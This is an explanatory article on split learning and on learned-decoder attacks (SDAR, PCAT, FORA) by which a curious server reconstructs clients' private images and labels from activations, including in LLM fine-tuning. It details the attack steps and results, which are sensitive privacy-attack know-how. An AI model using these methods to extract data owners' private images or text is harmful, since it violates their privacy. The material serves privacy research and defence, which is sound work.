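# Learned decoders that reconstruct inputs from split-learning activations, and why compression does not stop them

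## Split learning and what the server receives

Split learning is a way to train a neural network on data that its owner does not want to hand over. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first layer takes in the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last outputs a prediction. In split learning, the owner of the data, called the client, runs the first few layers on its own machine, and a server runs most or all of the rest. The images never leave the client. The client sends the server only the output of its last layer before the cut, which is called the activation, or "smashed data" in many papers.

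Whoever runs the server can try to reconstruct a client's images from the activations the client sends. One family of attacks trains a second network, a decoder, to turn activations back into images, which are often recognisable. Clients also have a reason to compress activations, which are large and must be sent to the server at every training step. This compression protects privacy only partly, and sometimes not at all.

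Gupta and Raskar introduced split learning in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (2018). Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues adapted it to hospitals in *Split learning for health* (2018), because hospitals often hold too few diagnostic images to train a good model alone and face legal limits on pooling them. In federated learning, the usual alternative, every participant trains a full copy of the model, which is demanding for a weak device, and a server combines the updates. In *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025), Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues recommend split learning for phones, wearables and embedded sensors because the client never has to store or train the whole network.

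Split learning can require far less computation from each client than federated learning. With 100 clients training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Vepakomma and colleagues list 0.15 trillion operations per client for split learning and 29.4 trillion for federated learning. Whether split learning also reduces traffic depends on the number of clients. In a second comparison, a client needed 6 GB for split learning and 3 GB for federated learning when there were 100 clients, but 1.2 GB and 2.4 GB when there were 500. A split-learning client sends something for every image it holds, so it sends less when the same data is spread over more clients, while a federated client has to send model updates however few images it has.

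### One training step

Training works on batches, small groups of images that pass through the network together. Write *f* for the client's layers and *g* for the server's. The last layer of *f* is the cut layer. In the vanilla form of split learning, one step on a batch of images *x* with labels *y* goes like this:

1. The client computes the activation *z* = *f*(*x*) and sends it to the server along with the labels.
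2. The server computes the predictions *g*(*z*) and compares them with the labels. The result is the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions are.
3. The server works backwards through its own layers to find the gradient, which gives for each number in the network how the loss would change if that number moved slightly. It uses the gradient to adjust *g*.
4. The server sends the client the gradient of the loss with respect to *z*. The client carries on backwards through *f* and adjusts its own layers.

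The chain rule lets the two machines train together without showing each other their weights. The gradient for the client's weights is the derivative of the loss with respect to *z*, which the server sends, multiplied by the derivative of *z* with respect to those weights, which the client computes itself.

Vanilla split learning reveals the labels to the server, and a label, such as a diagnosis, may be as sensitive as the image. U-shaped split learning keeps the labels on the client. The client holds the first layers *f* and the last layers *h*, while the server holds only the middle layers *g*. The server returns its output *u* = *g*(*z*), and the client finishes the prediction, computes the loss and starts the backward pass. Each training step now requires four messages between the client and the server.

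| Message, in order | Direction | Vanilla | U-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation *z* | client to server | yes, with labels | yes, without labels |
| Server's output *u* | server to client | no | yes |
| Gradient with respect to *u* | client to server | no | yes |
| Gradient with respect to *z* | server to client | yes | yes |

The server can sometimes infer labels that the client withholds. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) showed that when the client retains only the final layer, the server can do this with perfect accuracy from the gradients of single training examples.

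In the simplest arrangement with several clients, they take turns, each starting from the weights the previous one left. Erdoğan and colleagues point out that, to the server, these clients behave like a single client that owns all the data, and the server can attack each in turn.

### The honest-but-curious server

Most work on reconstruction assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol while its operator tries to infer private data from what it receives. The server returns correct gradients, so the model trains normally and the client notices nothing wrong. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, call such attacks passive. An active server tampers with training. In the best-known active attack, it sends forged gradients that push the client's layers towards outputs the server can already decode. Clients can test for this attack, but Liu, Wang and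 colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe newer versions that evade the tests.

Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, describe what a passive attacker running the server has access to. It has the weights of its own layers as they change during training, every activation the client sends, and the gradients that pass in both directions. It also has auxiliary images that resemble the client's but include none of them. In vanilla split learning, it has the labels too.

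The assumption most open to dispute is that the server has auxiliary data resembling the client's. Zhu and colleagues defend it by arguing that client and server must agree on the task and the kind of data before they can choose a network, so the server knows what to collect. In their main experiments, they split a standard dataset into two halves with no shared images, one for the client and one for the attacker, which is about as close a match as an attacker could expect. A server that trains on scans of a rare disease may find no comparable public data, so they also tested smaller and less closely matched sets.

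They also start by assuming that the server knows the architecture of the client's layers (their number, types and sizes) but not their weights. They later drop this assumption, so that the server knows only the dimensions of the input and output. Knowledge of the architecture is realistic enough, since the party that runs the server often designs the model. It is also prudent to assume that the server knows about any defence. *The Art of Mixology* (2026), which deals with language models, assumes that the attacker knows the client's protective mechanism and can adapt to it, but doesn't know the random values that the client draws in private.

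The server cannot read the weights of the client's layers, *f*. It also cannot query *f*, meaning feed in an image of its choice and look at the activation that comes out, because the client alone decides what goes in. A server that could query *f* would run its auxiliary images through it, collect pairs of activation and image, and train a decoder on them. *Guarding the Middle* (2026) writes the attacker's objective this way, with the attacker's own dataset passing through the client's layers, and describes it as what the server does "in theory". Without access to *f*, the server has the client's activations and its own images but no matching pairs, so it has to build a stand-in for *f* to connect the two.

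The restriction weakens when the client adapts a large language model that is already trained, as companies often do, because the server may hold the same starting model. According to *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the adaptation changes the weights so little that the server can use its own copy to predict the client's labels accurately. In a language model, the label for each position is the next word-piece of the text, so, as Liu and colleagues observe, a server that steals the labels has effectively stolen the text.

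### What "batch level" means

An attacker can invert activations one at a time. It starts from a guess at the image and adjusts the guess until a stand-in for the client's layers produces an activation close to the one the client sent. It then starts from scratch on the next image. Erdoğan and colleagues, who use this kind of attack, report one to five minutes per image on a personal computer. At that rate, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would take between five weeks and six months.

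A batch-level attack, such as SDAR by Zhu and colleagues, trains one decoder for all the client's images. At each training step, the server receives a batch of activations, draws a batch of its own auxiliary images, and uses both to improve the decoder and its stand-in for the client's network. It then reconstructs every image in the client's batch by passing the received activations through the decoder once, with no search.

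Learned decoders are older than split learning. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) reports that a learned inverse takes about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with the 6 seconds that earlier researchers had reported for optimising each image separately. The attacker also has to train the decoder and keep it matched to client layers that change at every step. But Zhu and colleagues estimate that the attack takes the same order of computation as the training the server is already doing, and the reconstructions keep improving as more batches arrive. The per-image attack does have one advantage, since it needs no auxiliary data.

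"Batch level" describes how the attacker works, not how the client packages its data. The server still receives a separate activation for each image and decodes each image from its own activation, unlike in schemes that compress a whole batch into one payload.

### Why clients compress

*LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro et al., 2026) gives a typical example using ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with about 11 million weights. The client runs only the opening layers, which have between roughly 9,500 and 83,500 weights depending on where the model is split. For each CIFAR-10 image, those layers output 64 grids of 8×8 values, or 4,096 numbers. The image itself is 32×32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, so the activation contains more numbers than the image.

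Over a full training run this adds up to 152.6 GB (counting a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes). For each image, the client sends 4,096 numbers to the server and receives a gradient of another 4,096, at four bytes per number, and training covers 50,000 images for 100 epochs (complete passes through the data). The calculation is for five clients, but they divide one training set among them, so a single client with all the images would generate the same total.

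To reduce this traffic, the client compresses the *d* numbers of the activation into a payload of *k* numbers and sends that instead, for a compression ratio of *d*/*k*. The server returns the gradient with respect to the payload, so the gradient shrinks by the same factor. At a ratio of 8, the payload has 512 numbers and total traffic falls to 19.1 GB. At a ratio of 16, the total is 9.5 GB. At 32, it is 4.8 GB, and the payload has only 128 numbers per image, 1/24 as many as the image itself.

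These totals cover only the first cut, and the U-shaped form adds a second crossing. Liu and colleagues say this doubles the traffic, which holds if both crossings are equally wide, but here the second is narrower. The client's final layers have 5,130 weights, exactly the number in a single layer from 512 inputs to ten classes, so the server must send 512 numbers per image. Together with their gradients, these come to about 19 GB over the run. That is small beside the 152.6 GB at the first cut, but four times what remains there after 32-fold compression. Unless the server's output is also reduced, total traffic falls only about sevenfold.

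### Scoring a reconstruction

Researchers measure how much an attack recovers by comparing each reconstruction with the private image. Four scores are standard, and whether a higher or lower value means a closer match depends on the score.

| Score | What it compares | Identical images | A worse reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE (mean squared error) | pixel values | 0 | higher |
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | pixel values, on a logarithmic scale | no upper limit | lower |
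| SSIM (structural similarity) | brightness, contrast and structure | 1 | lower |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | features from a trained image network | 0 | higher |

A worse reconstruction means less measured leakage, so a client wants high MSE and LPIPS and low PSNR and SSIM. LPIPS is a distance, despite the word "similarity" in its full name.

MSE and PSNR carry the same information for a single image. When pixel values run from 0 to 1,

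PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE), in decibels (dB).

Cihangiroglu and colleagues ran SDAR on uncompressed activations and obtained an MSE of 0.0076, which is a PSNR of 21.2 dB. The square root of 0.0076 is about 0.087, so a typical pixel was off by about 9% of the full range from black to white. The PSNR falls by 10 dB when the MSE is ten times larger and by about 3 dB when it doubles.

The other two scores, SSIM and LPIPS, are used because pixel error is a poor guide to what a person would recognise. A slight shift or a change of overall tint can raise the MSE a good deal and leave the subject obvious. MSE can also rank two cases in the opposite order from SSIM and LPIPS. When Cihangiroglu and colleagues attacked two compressors at the same ratio of 8, the MSE was 0.0185 for the first and 0.0163 for the second, so the second seems to leak slightly more. But the second also had a lower SSIM (0.52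 against 0.68) and a higher LPIPS (0.47 against 0.35), which both indicate that it leaks less.

Plain backgrounds can make a poor decoder score well. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most of every image is black, so a decoder that returns a solid black square gets most of the pixels right. For such images, the same team also computed the MSE over only the foreground, meaning pixels whose true brightness exceeds 0.1.

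## Training a stand-in for the client and a decoder for it

The server doesn't have the client's activations paired with the images that produced them, so it makes its own pairs. It trains a substitute encoder, a network that behaves like the client's layers, and runs its auxiliary images through it. It then trains a substitute decoder to turn the outputs back into images, and applies that decoder to the activations the client sends. The decoder works on the client's activations only if the substitute encoder represents images in nearly the same way as the client's layers do.

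Zhu and colleagues developed their attack, SDAR (Simulator Decoding with Adversarial Regularization), from a simpler attack that fails. Most of SDAR's design follows from why the simpler attack fails.

### The naive attack

Write *e* for the substitute encoder and *r* for the substitute decoder. The server gives both random starting weights. After each ordinary training step with the client, it draws a batch of auxiliary images *x′* with labels *y′*, passes them through *e* and then through its own layers *g*, and adjusts *e* to reduce the classification loss

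ℓ(*g*(*e*(*x′*)), *y′*).

During this step the server keeps *g* frozen, so the gradient passes back through *g* but updates only the weights of *e*. Meanwhile the server trains *r* to minimise the MSE between each auxiliary image *x′* and its reconstruction *r*(*e*(*x′*)).

There are two reasons to freeze *g*. First, an honest-but-curious server has to train *g* on the client's data alone, since updates from other images would alter the model the two parties agreed to train. Second, freezing makes the attack work better. *g* has already adapted to the client's activations and classifies correctly only when the right features appear in the right positions, so *e* can lower its loss only by producing outputs that *g* can already classify. If *g* were trained too, the two networks could settle on any internal code that let *g* classify correctly, and *e* would not need to resemble the client's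 layers.

So the server's own weights leak information, even though the server never handles a private image. *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) measured this leak on LeNet-5, a small classifier for handwritten digits, split after its second layer. For the attack, the server had ten labelled MNIST images, one per digit, and did not use the client's activations. A complete network trained on those ten images classified 51% of test digits correctly. Accuracy rose to 83% when the server instead trained only a substitute encoder in front of its finished, frozen layers, and to 91% when it trained the encoder alongside split learning, so that the encoder followed *g* through its successive versions.

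### Why the decoder fails on private images

Zhu and colleagues tried the naive attack on CIFAR-10. The substitute encoder reached about the same classification loss on the auxiliary images as the client's real layers did on the private ones, and the decoder reconstructed auxiliary images accurately. But when they fed the decoder the client's real activations, the error did not converge and the reconstructed images were garbled.

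They blame overfitting. The server trains *e* only on auxiliary images, so *e* can learn features that suit those images and differ from the client's features. They also point to differences in distribution between the two sets of images, but these can't fully explain the problem, because the two sets were halves of the same dataset. A more basic difficulty is that the classification loss constrains *e* only through the label *g* predicts, and many different activations lead to the same label. A decoder is much more sensitive to differences in activations, because it was trained on those of *e*. If the client's layers encode, say, the colour of the background differently, the decoder will get the background wrong even though classification doesn't depend on it.

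In Gao and Zhang's results, a substitute encoder's accuracy is only loosely related to how closely its activations match the client's. They trained substitute encoders with several architectures against the same CIFAR-10 client, then measured each encoder's accuracy when joined to the server's layers and the mean squared distance between its activations and the client's. An encoder with the client's own architecture reached 88.9% accuracy at a distance of 0.0134. A simpler encoder was almost as accurate, at 87.5%, but its distance was about twice as large, at 0.0279.

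### PCAT

PCAT (pseudo-client attack) makes some refinements to the naive attack. The server trains its encoder while split learning is under way, as in the 91% result above. Liu and colleagues say this steers the encoder away from solutions that classify well but have mismatched internal features. In the vanilla form, the server also picks auxiliary images whose labels match those in the client's current batch, which makes the two sets of gradients more alike. On CIFAR-10, this narrowed the accuracy gap between the copied model and the real one from 9.1 to 6.0 percentage points. The server also waits before starting, because its layers give poor guidance while they are still close to random. In the digit experiment, a delay of 100 batches raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.1%.

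To reconstruct images, the server trains a decoder on the outputs of the finished encoder and applies it to the client's activations. Gao and Zhang expect rough results because the server may have very few training images, so they add a second stage. The server holds the encoder fixed and adjusts each reconstructed image until the encoder's output is close to the activation the client sent. This is again a per-image search, but it starts from a reasonable guess and uses an encoder that is already trained.

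Gao and Zhang often gave the server only 0.1% to 5% as many images as the client had, but in many runs those images came from the client's own training set. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), which proposes a competing attack, objects that PCAT relies too heavily on private data. This criticism is fair to the experiments but less fair to the method, which doesn't require the two sets to overlap. Gao and Zhang ran some tests with separate images. They also found that the copied model was more accurate when the server's images matched the client's more closely, so the runs with shared images probably make the attack look stronger than it is.

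### Adding two discriminators

SDAR keeps the naive attack's training scheme and adds two networks called discriminators. Discriminators come from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations, a discriminator learns to tell them from real data, and each improves by training against the other. A discriminator outputs its estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that its input is real.

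The first discriminator, *D*₁, compares activations. The client's activations *z* count as real, and those of the substitute encoder, *z′* = *e*(*x′*), count as fake. The server trains *D*₁ to minimise

−log *D*₁(*z*) − log(1 − *D*₁(*z′*)),

which is small when *D*₁ gives a high score to real activations and a low score to fake ones. The loss for the substitute encoder now has two terms:

ℓ(*g*(*z′*), *y′*) − λ₁ · log *D*₁(*z′*).

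The first term is the classification loss from the naive attack. The second is the adversarial term, which is large when *D*₁ classifies *z′* as fake and shrinks as *z′* becomes harder to distinguish from the client's activations. In the naive attack, the encoder could produce any activations that *g* classified correctly. With the adversarial term, their overall statistics must also match those of the activations the client sends. The server needs only real activations for this, not matching pairs, and it receives a new batch at every step.

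The second discriminator, *D*₂, compares images. Auxiliary images count as real, and the decoder's reconstructions of the client's images, *r*(*z*), count as fake. The server trains *D*₂ to minimise

−log *D*₂(*x′*) − log(1 − *D*₂(*r*(*z*))),

and trains the decoder to minimise

MSE(*x′*, *r*(*z′*)) − λ₂ · log *D*₂(*r*(*z*)).

The MSE term trains the decoder to invert the substitute encoder on auxiliary images, which the server can compare with the reconstructions. The adversarial term applies to the client's activations, for which the server doesn't have the original images. This term can make a reconstruction look more like a natural photograph, but it does not measure whether the reconstruction matches the client's image.

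The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the adversarial terms count. Zhu and colleagues used λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.00001 in all their vanilla experiments. When a discriminator can do no better than guess, it outputs 0.5, so the adversarial term is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, before weighting. After weighting, it adds about 0.014 to the encoder's loss and about 0.000007 to the decoder's.

In the vanilla form, the server also has the label of every private image, and SDAR gives it to the decoder and both discriminators. A small trainable layer turns the label into a grid of numbers with the same height and width as the activation, and the server attaches that grid to the input as an extra channel. If the label is "horse", the decoder can use it to reconstruct the image, and *D*₁ can test whether an activation resembles those the client produces for horses.

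Zhu and colleagues removed these parts one at a time to see what each contributed, testing on CIFAR-10 with the client holding seven blocks of the network.

| Version of SDAR | MSE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.0212 |
| Without labels as an extra input | 0.0229 |
| Without the image discriminator *D*₂ | 0.0234 |
| Without the activation discriminator *D*₁ | 0.0579 |
| Without either discriminator | 0.0607 |

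Nearly all of the improvement comes from *D*₁. Without it, SDAR does no better than PCAT, which scored 0.0568 in the same setting. The gains from *D*₂ and from the labels are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.0015 to 0.0021. A small effect from *D*₂ is unsurprising, because λ₂ is tiny and Zhu and colleagues trained *D*₂ with a learning rate of 10⁻⁸, compared with 10⁻³ for the substitute encoder. At that rate, the weights of *D*₂ can hardly have moved from their random starting values in 20,000 training steps.

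### One batch, start to finish

At each step of vanilla split learning, the server does its ordinary work first and then runs the attack:

1. The client sends activations *z* for 128 private images, along with their labels *y*. The server completes the training step as usual, which updates *g*.
2. The server draws a batch of auxiliary images *x′* with labels *y′* and runs them through the substitute encoder to get *z′*.
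3. It passes *z′* through the frozen *g* to get predictions for the auxiliary images.
4. It runs the decoder on both sets of activations. From *z′* it gets reconstructions of the auxiliary images, and from *z* it gets reconstructions of the private ones.
5. It computes the four losses above and uses each to update one network: the substitute encoder, *D*₁, the decoder and *D*₂.
6. It runs the updated decoder on *z* once more and saves the 128 results.

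Steps 2 to 6 do not affect the messages to the client. The attack modestly increases the server's running time. On half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, a training step at the deepest of the four main cuts took 0.174 seconds with SDAR and 0.132 seconds with PCAT.

### When the client keeps the last layers

In the U-shaped form, the server has neither the private labels nor the last layers, *h*, so it cannot compute a classification loss with *g* alone. SDAR adds another network, written *t* here, as a substitute for *h*. The server trains *e* and *t* together, with *g* frozen between them, to classify auxiliary images through *t*(*g*(*e*(*x′*))). If *t* ends up behaving like *h*, the server can also infer the private labels by passing the client's activations through *g* and *t*.

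Overfitting is a bigger danger here than in the vanilla form, where every layer after *e* was fixed and had learned from the client's data. Now the final layers can adapt to whatever *e* produces, so *e* and *t* can together fit the auxiliary labels without either resembling the client's layers. Zhu and colleagues counter this with random label flipping. Each time the server draws an auxiliary image, it has probability *p* of replacing the label with one chosen at random from all the classes. With *p* = 0.2 and ten classes, about 18% of labels are wrong, since a random replacement is sometimes correct. The wrong labels change from one draw to the next, so memorising them doesn't help, and the networks do better by learning features that hold across many images. Without flipping, SDAR's accuracy at inferring labels dropped sharply, in the worst case to nearly zero, which is worse than guessing.

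With flipping, withholding the labels did little to protect the images. For the deepest of the four cuts on CIFAR-10, the MSE was 0.0247, compared with 0.0212 in the vanilla form. SDAR also recovered more than 98% of the private labels at every cut, partly because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes. It recovered about 74% of labels on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and about 40% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. PCAT's label accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% at the shallowest cut to 15% at the deepest, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

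These U-shaped results depend on some tuning. Zhu and colleagues tried several values of λ₁ and *p* for each dataset and network and kept the combination that worked best. A real server has no private images to score its results against, but Zhu and colleagues reply that it can store the activations, rerun the attack with different settings and keep every set of reconstructions. Its operator could probably tell a clear photograph from a garbled one, though perhaps not which of two clear versions was closer to the private image. In a handful of U-shaped runs, the adversarial training failed to converge and Zhu and colleagues had to restart it, which a real server could also do with stored activations.

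### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments use ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier made up mostly of nine blocks, each with a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. Zhu and colleagues placed the cut after the fourth, fifth, sixth or seventh block and called these split levels 4 to 7. They stopped at seven because with an eighth block the client would hold more weights than the server, which would defeat the purpose of split learning. They trained for 20,000 batches and repeated every experiment five times.

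They chose ResNet-20 because it is hard to attack. It has only 16 to 64 channels per layer, and at level 7 the client runs 15 of its layers. Gao and Zhang had tested PCAT on CIFAR-10 with a network of up to 512 channels and at most four convolutional layers on the client.

The table gives the average MSE in the vanilla form when there is as much auxiliary data as private data. The size of the activation follows from the network's design. UnSplit is the per-image attack by Erdoğan and colleagues.

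| Split level | Numbers per activation | SDAR | PCAT | UnSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8,192 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 | 0.0667 |
| 5 | 8,192 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 | 0.0673 |
| 6 | 8,192 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 | 0.0679 |
| 7 | 4,096 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 | 0.0663 |

UnSplit's images were unrecognisable at every level, so its error of about 0.067 roughly marks failure on this dataset. PCAT at level 7 is not much better. SDAR's error at level 7 is 63% lower than PCAT's at the same level, and slightly lower than PCAT's at level 4. A typical pixel in SDAR's reconstructions is off by about 15% of the full brightness range at level 7 and about 9% at level 4. Zhu and colleagues describe the reconstructions at the shallower cuts as nearly perfect.

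The 63% figure is the largest reduction Zhu and colleagues found when they ran the same comparison at level 7 on four datasets, with both ResNet-20 and PlainNet-20, a similar network without skip connections. Across the eight combinations, SDAR's error was 31% to 63% lower than PCAT's. PlainNet-20 was harder to attack, with an MSE of 0.0350 on CIFAR-10, so the headline result of an error below 0.025 holds for ResNet-20 but not for networks in general.

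PCAT may also have been at some disadvantage, because its code was not public and Zhu and colleagues wrote their own version from the published description. They mention matching the labels and delaying the start, but not the second stage, in which the server adjusts each image against the client's activation. A version with that stage might have recovered more. But it would still have relied on an encoder trained without *D*₁, and adjusting an image to fit the wrong encoder has limited benefit.

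Zhu and colleagues also compared SDAR with FSHA, the forged-gradient attack from *Unleashing the Tiger* (2020). At level 7 on CIFAR-10, the two attacks had close error curves and SDAR's images looked only slightly worse, even though an active attacker should have a large advantage because it can reshape the network it is trying to invert. SDAR also left the original training intact, while under FSHA the loss on the client's own task fell much more slowly.

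### How much auxiliary data the server needs

The results above assume the server has as many images as the client, drawn from the same dataset. Zhu and colleagues also tested smaller auxiliary sets for the server, again at level 7 on CIFAR-10.

| Auxiliary images, as a share of private images | MSE with ResNet-20 | MSE with PlainNet-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0212 | 0.0350 |
| 50% | 0.0225 | 0.0353 |
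| 20% | 0.0232 | 0.0365 |
| 10% | 0.0248 | 0.0363 |
| 5% | 0.0297 | 0.0435 |

With 5% of the auxiliary data, the error on ResNet-20 rose by 40% but was still about half of PCAT's error with the full set. A client therefore gains little protection from holding far more data than the server can collect, at least when the images are simple. The amount of data mattered more on harder tasks. With PlainNet-20 on Tiny ImageNet, the same cut raised the MSE from 0.0419 to 0.0650, which is close to failure.

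The kind of images the server has matters more. Zhu and colleagues removed whole classes from the auxiliary half of CIFAR-100. With ResNet-20, the MSE was 0.0220 with all 100 classes present, 0.0231 with five missing and 0.0329 with ten missing. These are averages over all the private images, so they do not show how well SDAR reconstructed the missing classes. Gao and Zhang tested that directly with PCAT, withholding every image of the digit 3 from the server in one experiment and every image of a deer in another. The server still reconstructed recognisable 3s and deer. However, the client had only one layer, so the activation stayed close to the image and the decoder depended less on having learned what the missing class looks like.

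In both experiments, the remaining auxiliary images came from the same dataset as the private ones, so the results don't show what would happen if the server's images came from a different source, such as another hospital's scanners. Gao and Zhang did try images from ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs, against a client training on CIFAR-10, and the copied model became less accurate. But in that test they measured only classification accuracy, not the quality of the reconstructions.

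SDAR and PCAT also both need labelled auxiliary data whose classes all appear in the client's data, so Zhu and colleagues could not use CIFAR-100 to attack a client training on CIFAR-10. The need for labels limits these attacks on specialised data, which an expert has to label. FSHA needs no labels, and Zhu and colleagues leave open whether a passive attack could also work without them.

The attack is also somewhat harder when several clients hold different data. When Zhu and colleagues divided the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet among clients who took turns training, the MSE rose from 0.0300 with one client to 0.0383 with two and 0.0419 with ten. They suggest that updates from different clients make the shared model converge less smoothly, which gives the substitute encoder a less stable target. But the server knows which client sent each batch, so it could collect suitable auxiliary images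 for each client.

### When the server does not know the architecture

Zhu and colleagues repeated the main experiment but gave the server only the size of the client's inputs and outputs. The client used ResNet-20 as before, and the server built its substitute encoder from ordinary convolutional layers. SDAR's MSE rose from 0.0084 to 0.0103 at level 4 and from 0.0212 to 0.0258 at level 7.

This is a fairly easy test. Zhu and colleagues built the server's network by removing the skip connections from the client's, so the number and size of the layers still matched. A server that knew nothing about the client's network would have to guess those too. Gao and Zhang varied the architecture more widely, but they measured the copied model's accuracy rather than its reconstructions. On MNIST, an encoder more complex than the client's did about as well as an exact match (97.1% against 97.2%), but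 a simpler one reached only 73.6%. An attacker who is unsure of the client's architecture should therefore choose a larger encoder over a smaller one.

### Depth and width

SDAR recovered less from deeper cuts. On all four datasets and with both networks, its error never fell as the cut moved from level 4 to level 7. Deeper layers may discard details that the classifier does not need. Activations also get smaller deeper in the network, but this can explain at most part of the effect. Between levels 4 and 6, the activation stays at 8,192 numbers, yet the MSE on CIFAR-10 rises by two-thirds, from 0.0084 to 0.0140. The MSE rises by another half at level 7, where the activation shrinks to 4,096 numbers, which is still more than the image has.

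A deeper cut also limits what the server can learn from its own weights, because each layer that moves to the client leaves the server with fewer weights that have adapted to private data. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why PCAT's label accuracy collapses at the deeper cuts in the U-shaped form.

Adding still more layers to the client did not stop SDAR. Zhu and colleagues tested splits up to level 9, where the client runs every convolutional layer and the server has just 650 weights. SDAR's error was still falling when training ended. No one would split a network there in practice, since the client would do nearly all the work.

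The pattern is also less regular for other attacks and networks. When PCAT attacked ResNet-20 on STL-10, a set of larger photographs, the MSE was 0.0821 at level 6 and 0.0747 at level 7, so the deeper cut leaked slightly more by this measure. Gao and Zhang attacked a client running the first part of MobileNet, a classifier designed for phones, and the reconstruction error fell slightly, from 0.0362 to 0.0339, when they gave the client more blocks. When an attack is close to failing, as PCAT was on STL-10, such differences may reflect the attack more than the activations. Still, a client can't assume that moving the cut one block deeper will reduce what a given attacker recovers.

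Width has the opposite effect from depth. Zhu and colleagues halved and doubled the number of channels in every layer and attacked the resulting networks at level 7. SDAR reconstructed images better from wider networks on every dataset, although the effect was weak for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, where the standard network was already easy to attack. This contradicts a common belief that wider networks are harder to attack because they are more complex. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to the size of the activation. Doubling the number of channels doubles the activation from 4,096 to 8,192 numbers, so it can hold more information about the image.

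The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changes more than the size of the activation. A wider network also has more weights on both sides of the cut, so the client's layers can preserve more detail and the server's layers can encode more about the private data. Isolating the effect of the number of values sent would require keeping the network the same and reducing only that number.

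## Other ways to learn or compute the inverse

SDAR and PCAT train the substitute encoder through the server's own layers, which requires labelled images from the client's classes. In *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues present FORA (Feature-Oriented Reconstruction Attack), which trains the substitute encoder using only unlabelled images and the activations the client sends. UnSplit needs no auxiliary images. FSHA tampers with training and so risks detection. A newer group of attacks assumes more access to the client's layers and uses an image generator to fill in lost detail.

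### FORA

Xu and colleagues trained three networks to detect smiles in face photographs, with identical settings except for the random seed. The networks relied on visibly different parts of the face. A server that simply trains its own network on the same task will therefore get an encoder that differs from the client's. But the activations reveal which features the client's layers extract, so FORA trains the substitute encoder *e* to produce activations like them. It has three stages:

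1. At each step of split learning, the server runs a batch of auxiliary images *x′* through *e* to get *z′* = *e*(*x′*). It adjusts *e* so that these outputs, as a group, resemble the activations *z* that the client has just sent.
2. After split learning ends, the server trains a decoder *r* to minimise the MSE between *x′* and *r*(*e*(*x′*)).
3. It applies *r* to activations it saved at the end of training, when the client's layers were in the state that *e* had learned to imitate.

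In the first stage, the server minimises the sum of two losses. One comes from a discriminator that works like *D*₁ in SDAR. The other is the multi-kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MK-MMD), a statistical distance between two sets of samples. It uses a kernel *k*(*a*, *b*), a function that scores how similar two activations are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*a* − *b*‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 when *a* and *b* are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The square of the distance is

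MMD² = E[*k*(*z*₁, *z*₂)] + E[*k*(*z′*₁, *z′*₂)] − 2 · E[*k*(*z*, *z′*)],

where E means an average over randomly drawn samples. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets follow the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero. "Multi-kernel" means that *k* is a weighted average of several kernels:

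*k* = Σⱼ βⱼ*k*ⱼ, with βⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ βⱼ = 1.

With Gaussian kernels, a small σ picks up fine differences between the sets and a large σ picks up differences in their overall position.

Both losses compare groups of activations, and neither links individual images to their activations. In principle, *e* could produce the right activations as a group but assign them to the wrong images, for example by giving cat images the activations that the client's layers give dog images. SDAR's classification loss penalises such a swap, but FORA has no equivalent loss. The risk is probably small at shallow cuts, where each value depends on a small patch of the image, and larger at deep ones.

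Xu and colleagues tested FORA on two clients, one training MobileNet on CIFAR-10 and the other training ResNet-18 on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, at 64×64 pixels. The server did not know the client's architecture. For the CIFAR-10 client, it had 5,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but adds pictures from ImageNet. The researchers removed any images that also appear in CIFAR-10. For the CelebA client, the server had 10,000 portraits from FFHQ, a separate collection of faces. For comparison, Xu and colleagues gave PCAT 5% of the client's own training images for CIFAR-10 and 10% for CelebA, because they consider such access part of that attack.

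The table gives the PSNR of the reconstructions in decibels, with the shallowest cut first.

| Cut | CIFAR-10: UnSplit | PCAT | FORA | CelebA: UnSplit | PCAT | FORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 11.03 | 22.10 | 25.87 | 9.26 | 13.45 | 17.72 |
| Layer 2 | 10.48 | 17.29 | 22.19 | 8.70 | 12.05 | 17.11 |
| Layer 3 | 11.14 | 13.18 | 18.93 | 10.66 | 11.63 | 14.19 |
| Layer 4 | 8.62 | 11.08 | 10.45 | 7.94 | 10.60 | 13.00 |

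At layer 2, a typical pixel in FORA's images was off by about 8% of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CelebA. FORA did better than PCAT except at the deepest CIFAR-10 cut. There its SSIM was also lower (0.030 against 0.121), although its LPIPS was slightly better (0.628 against 0.676). Both SSIM scores are close to zero, so neither attack recovered much there, and their order means little.

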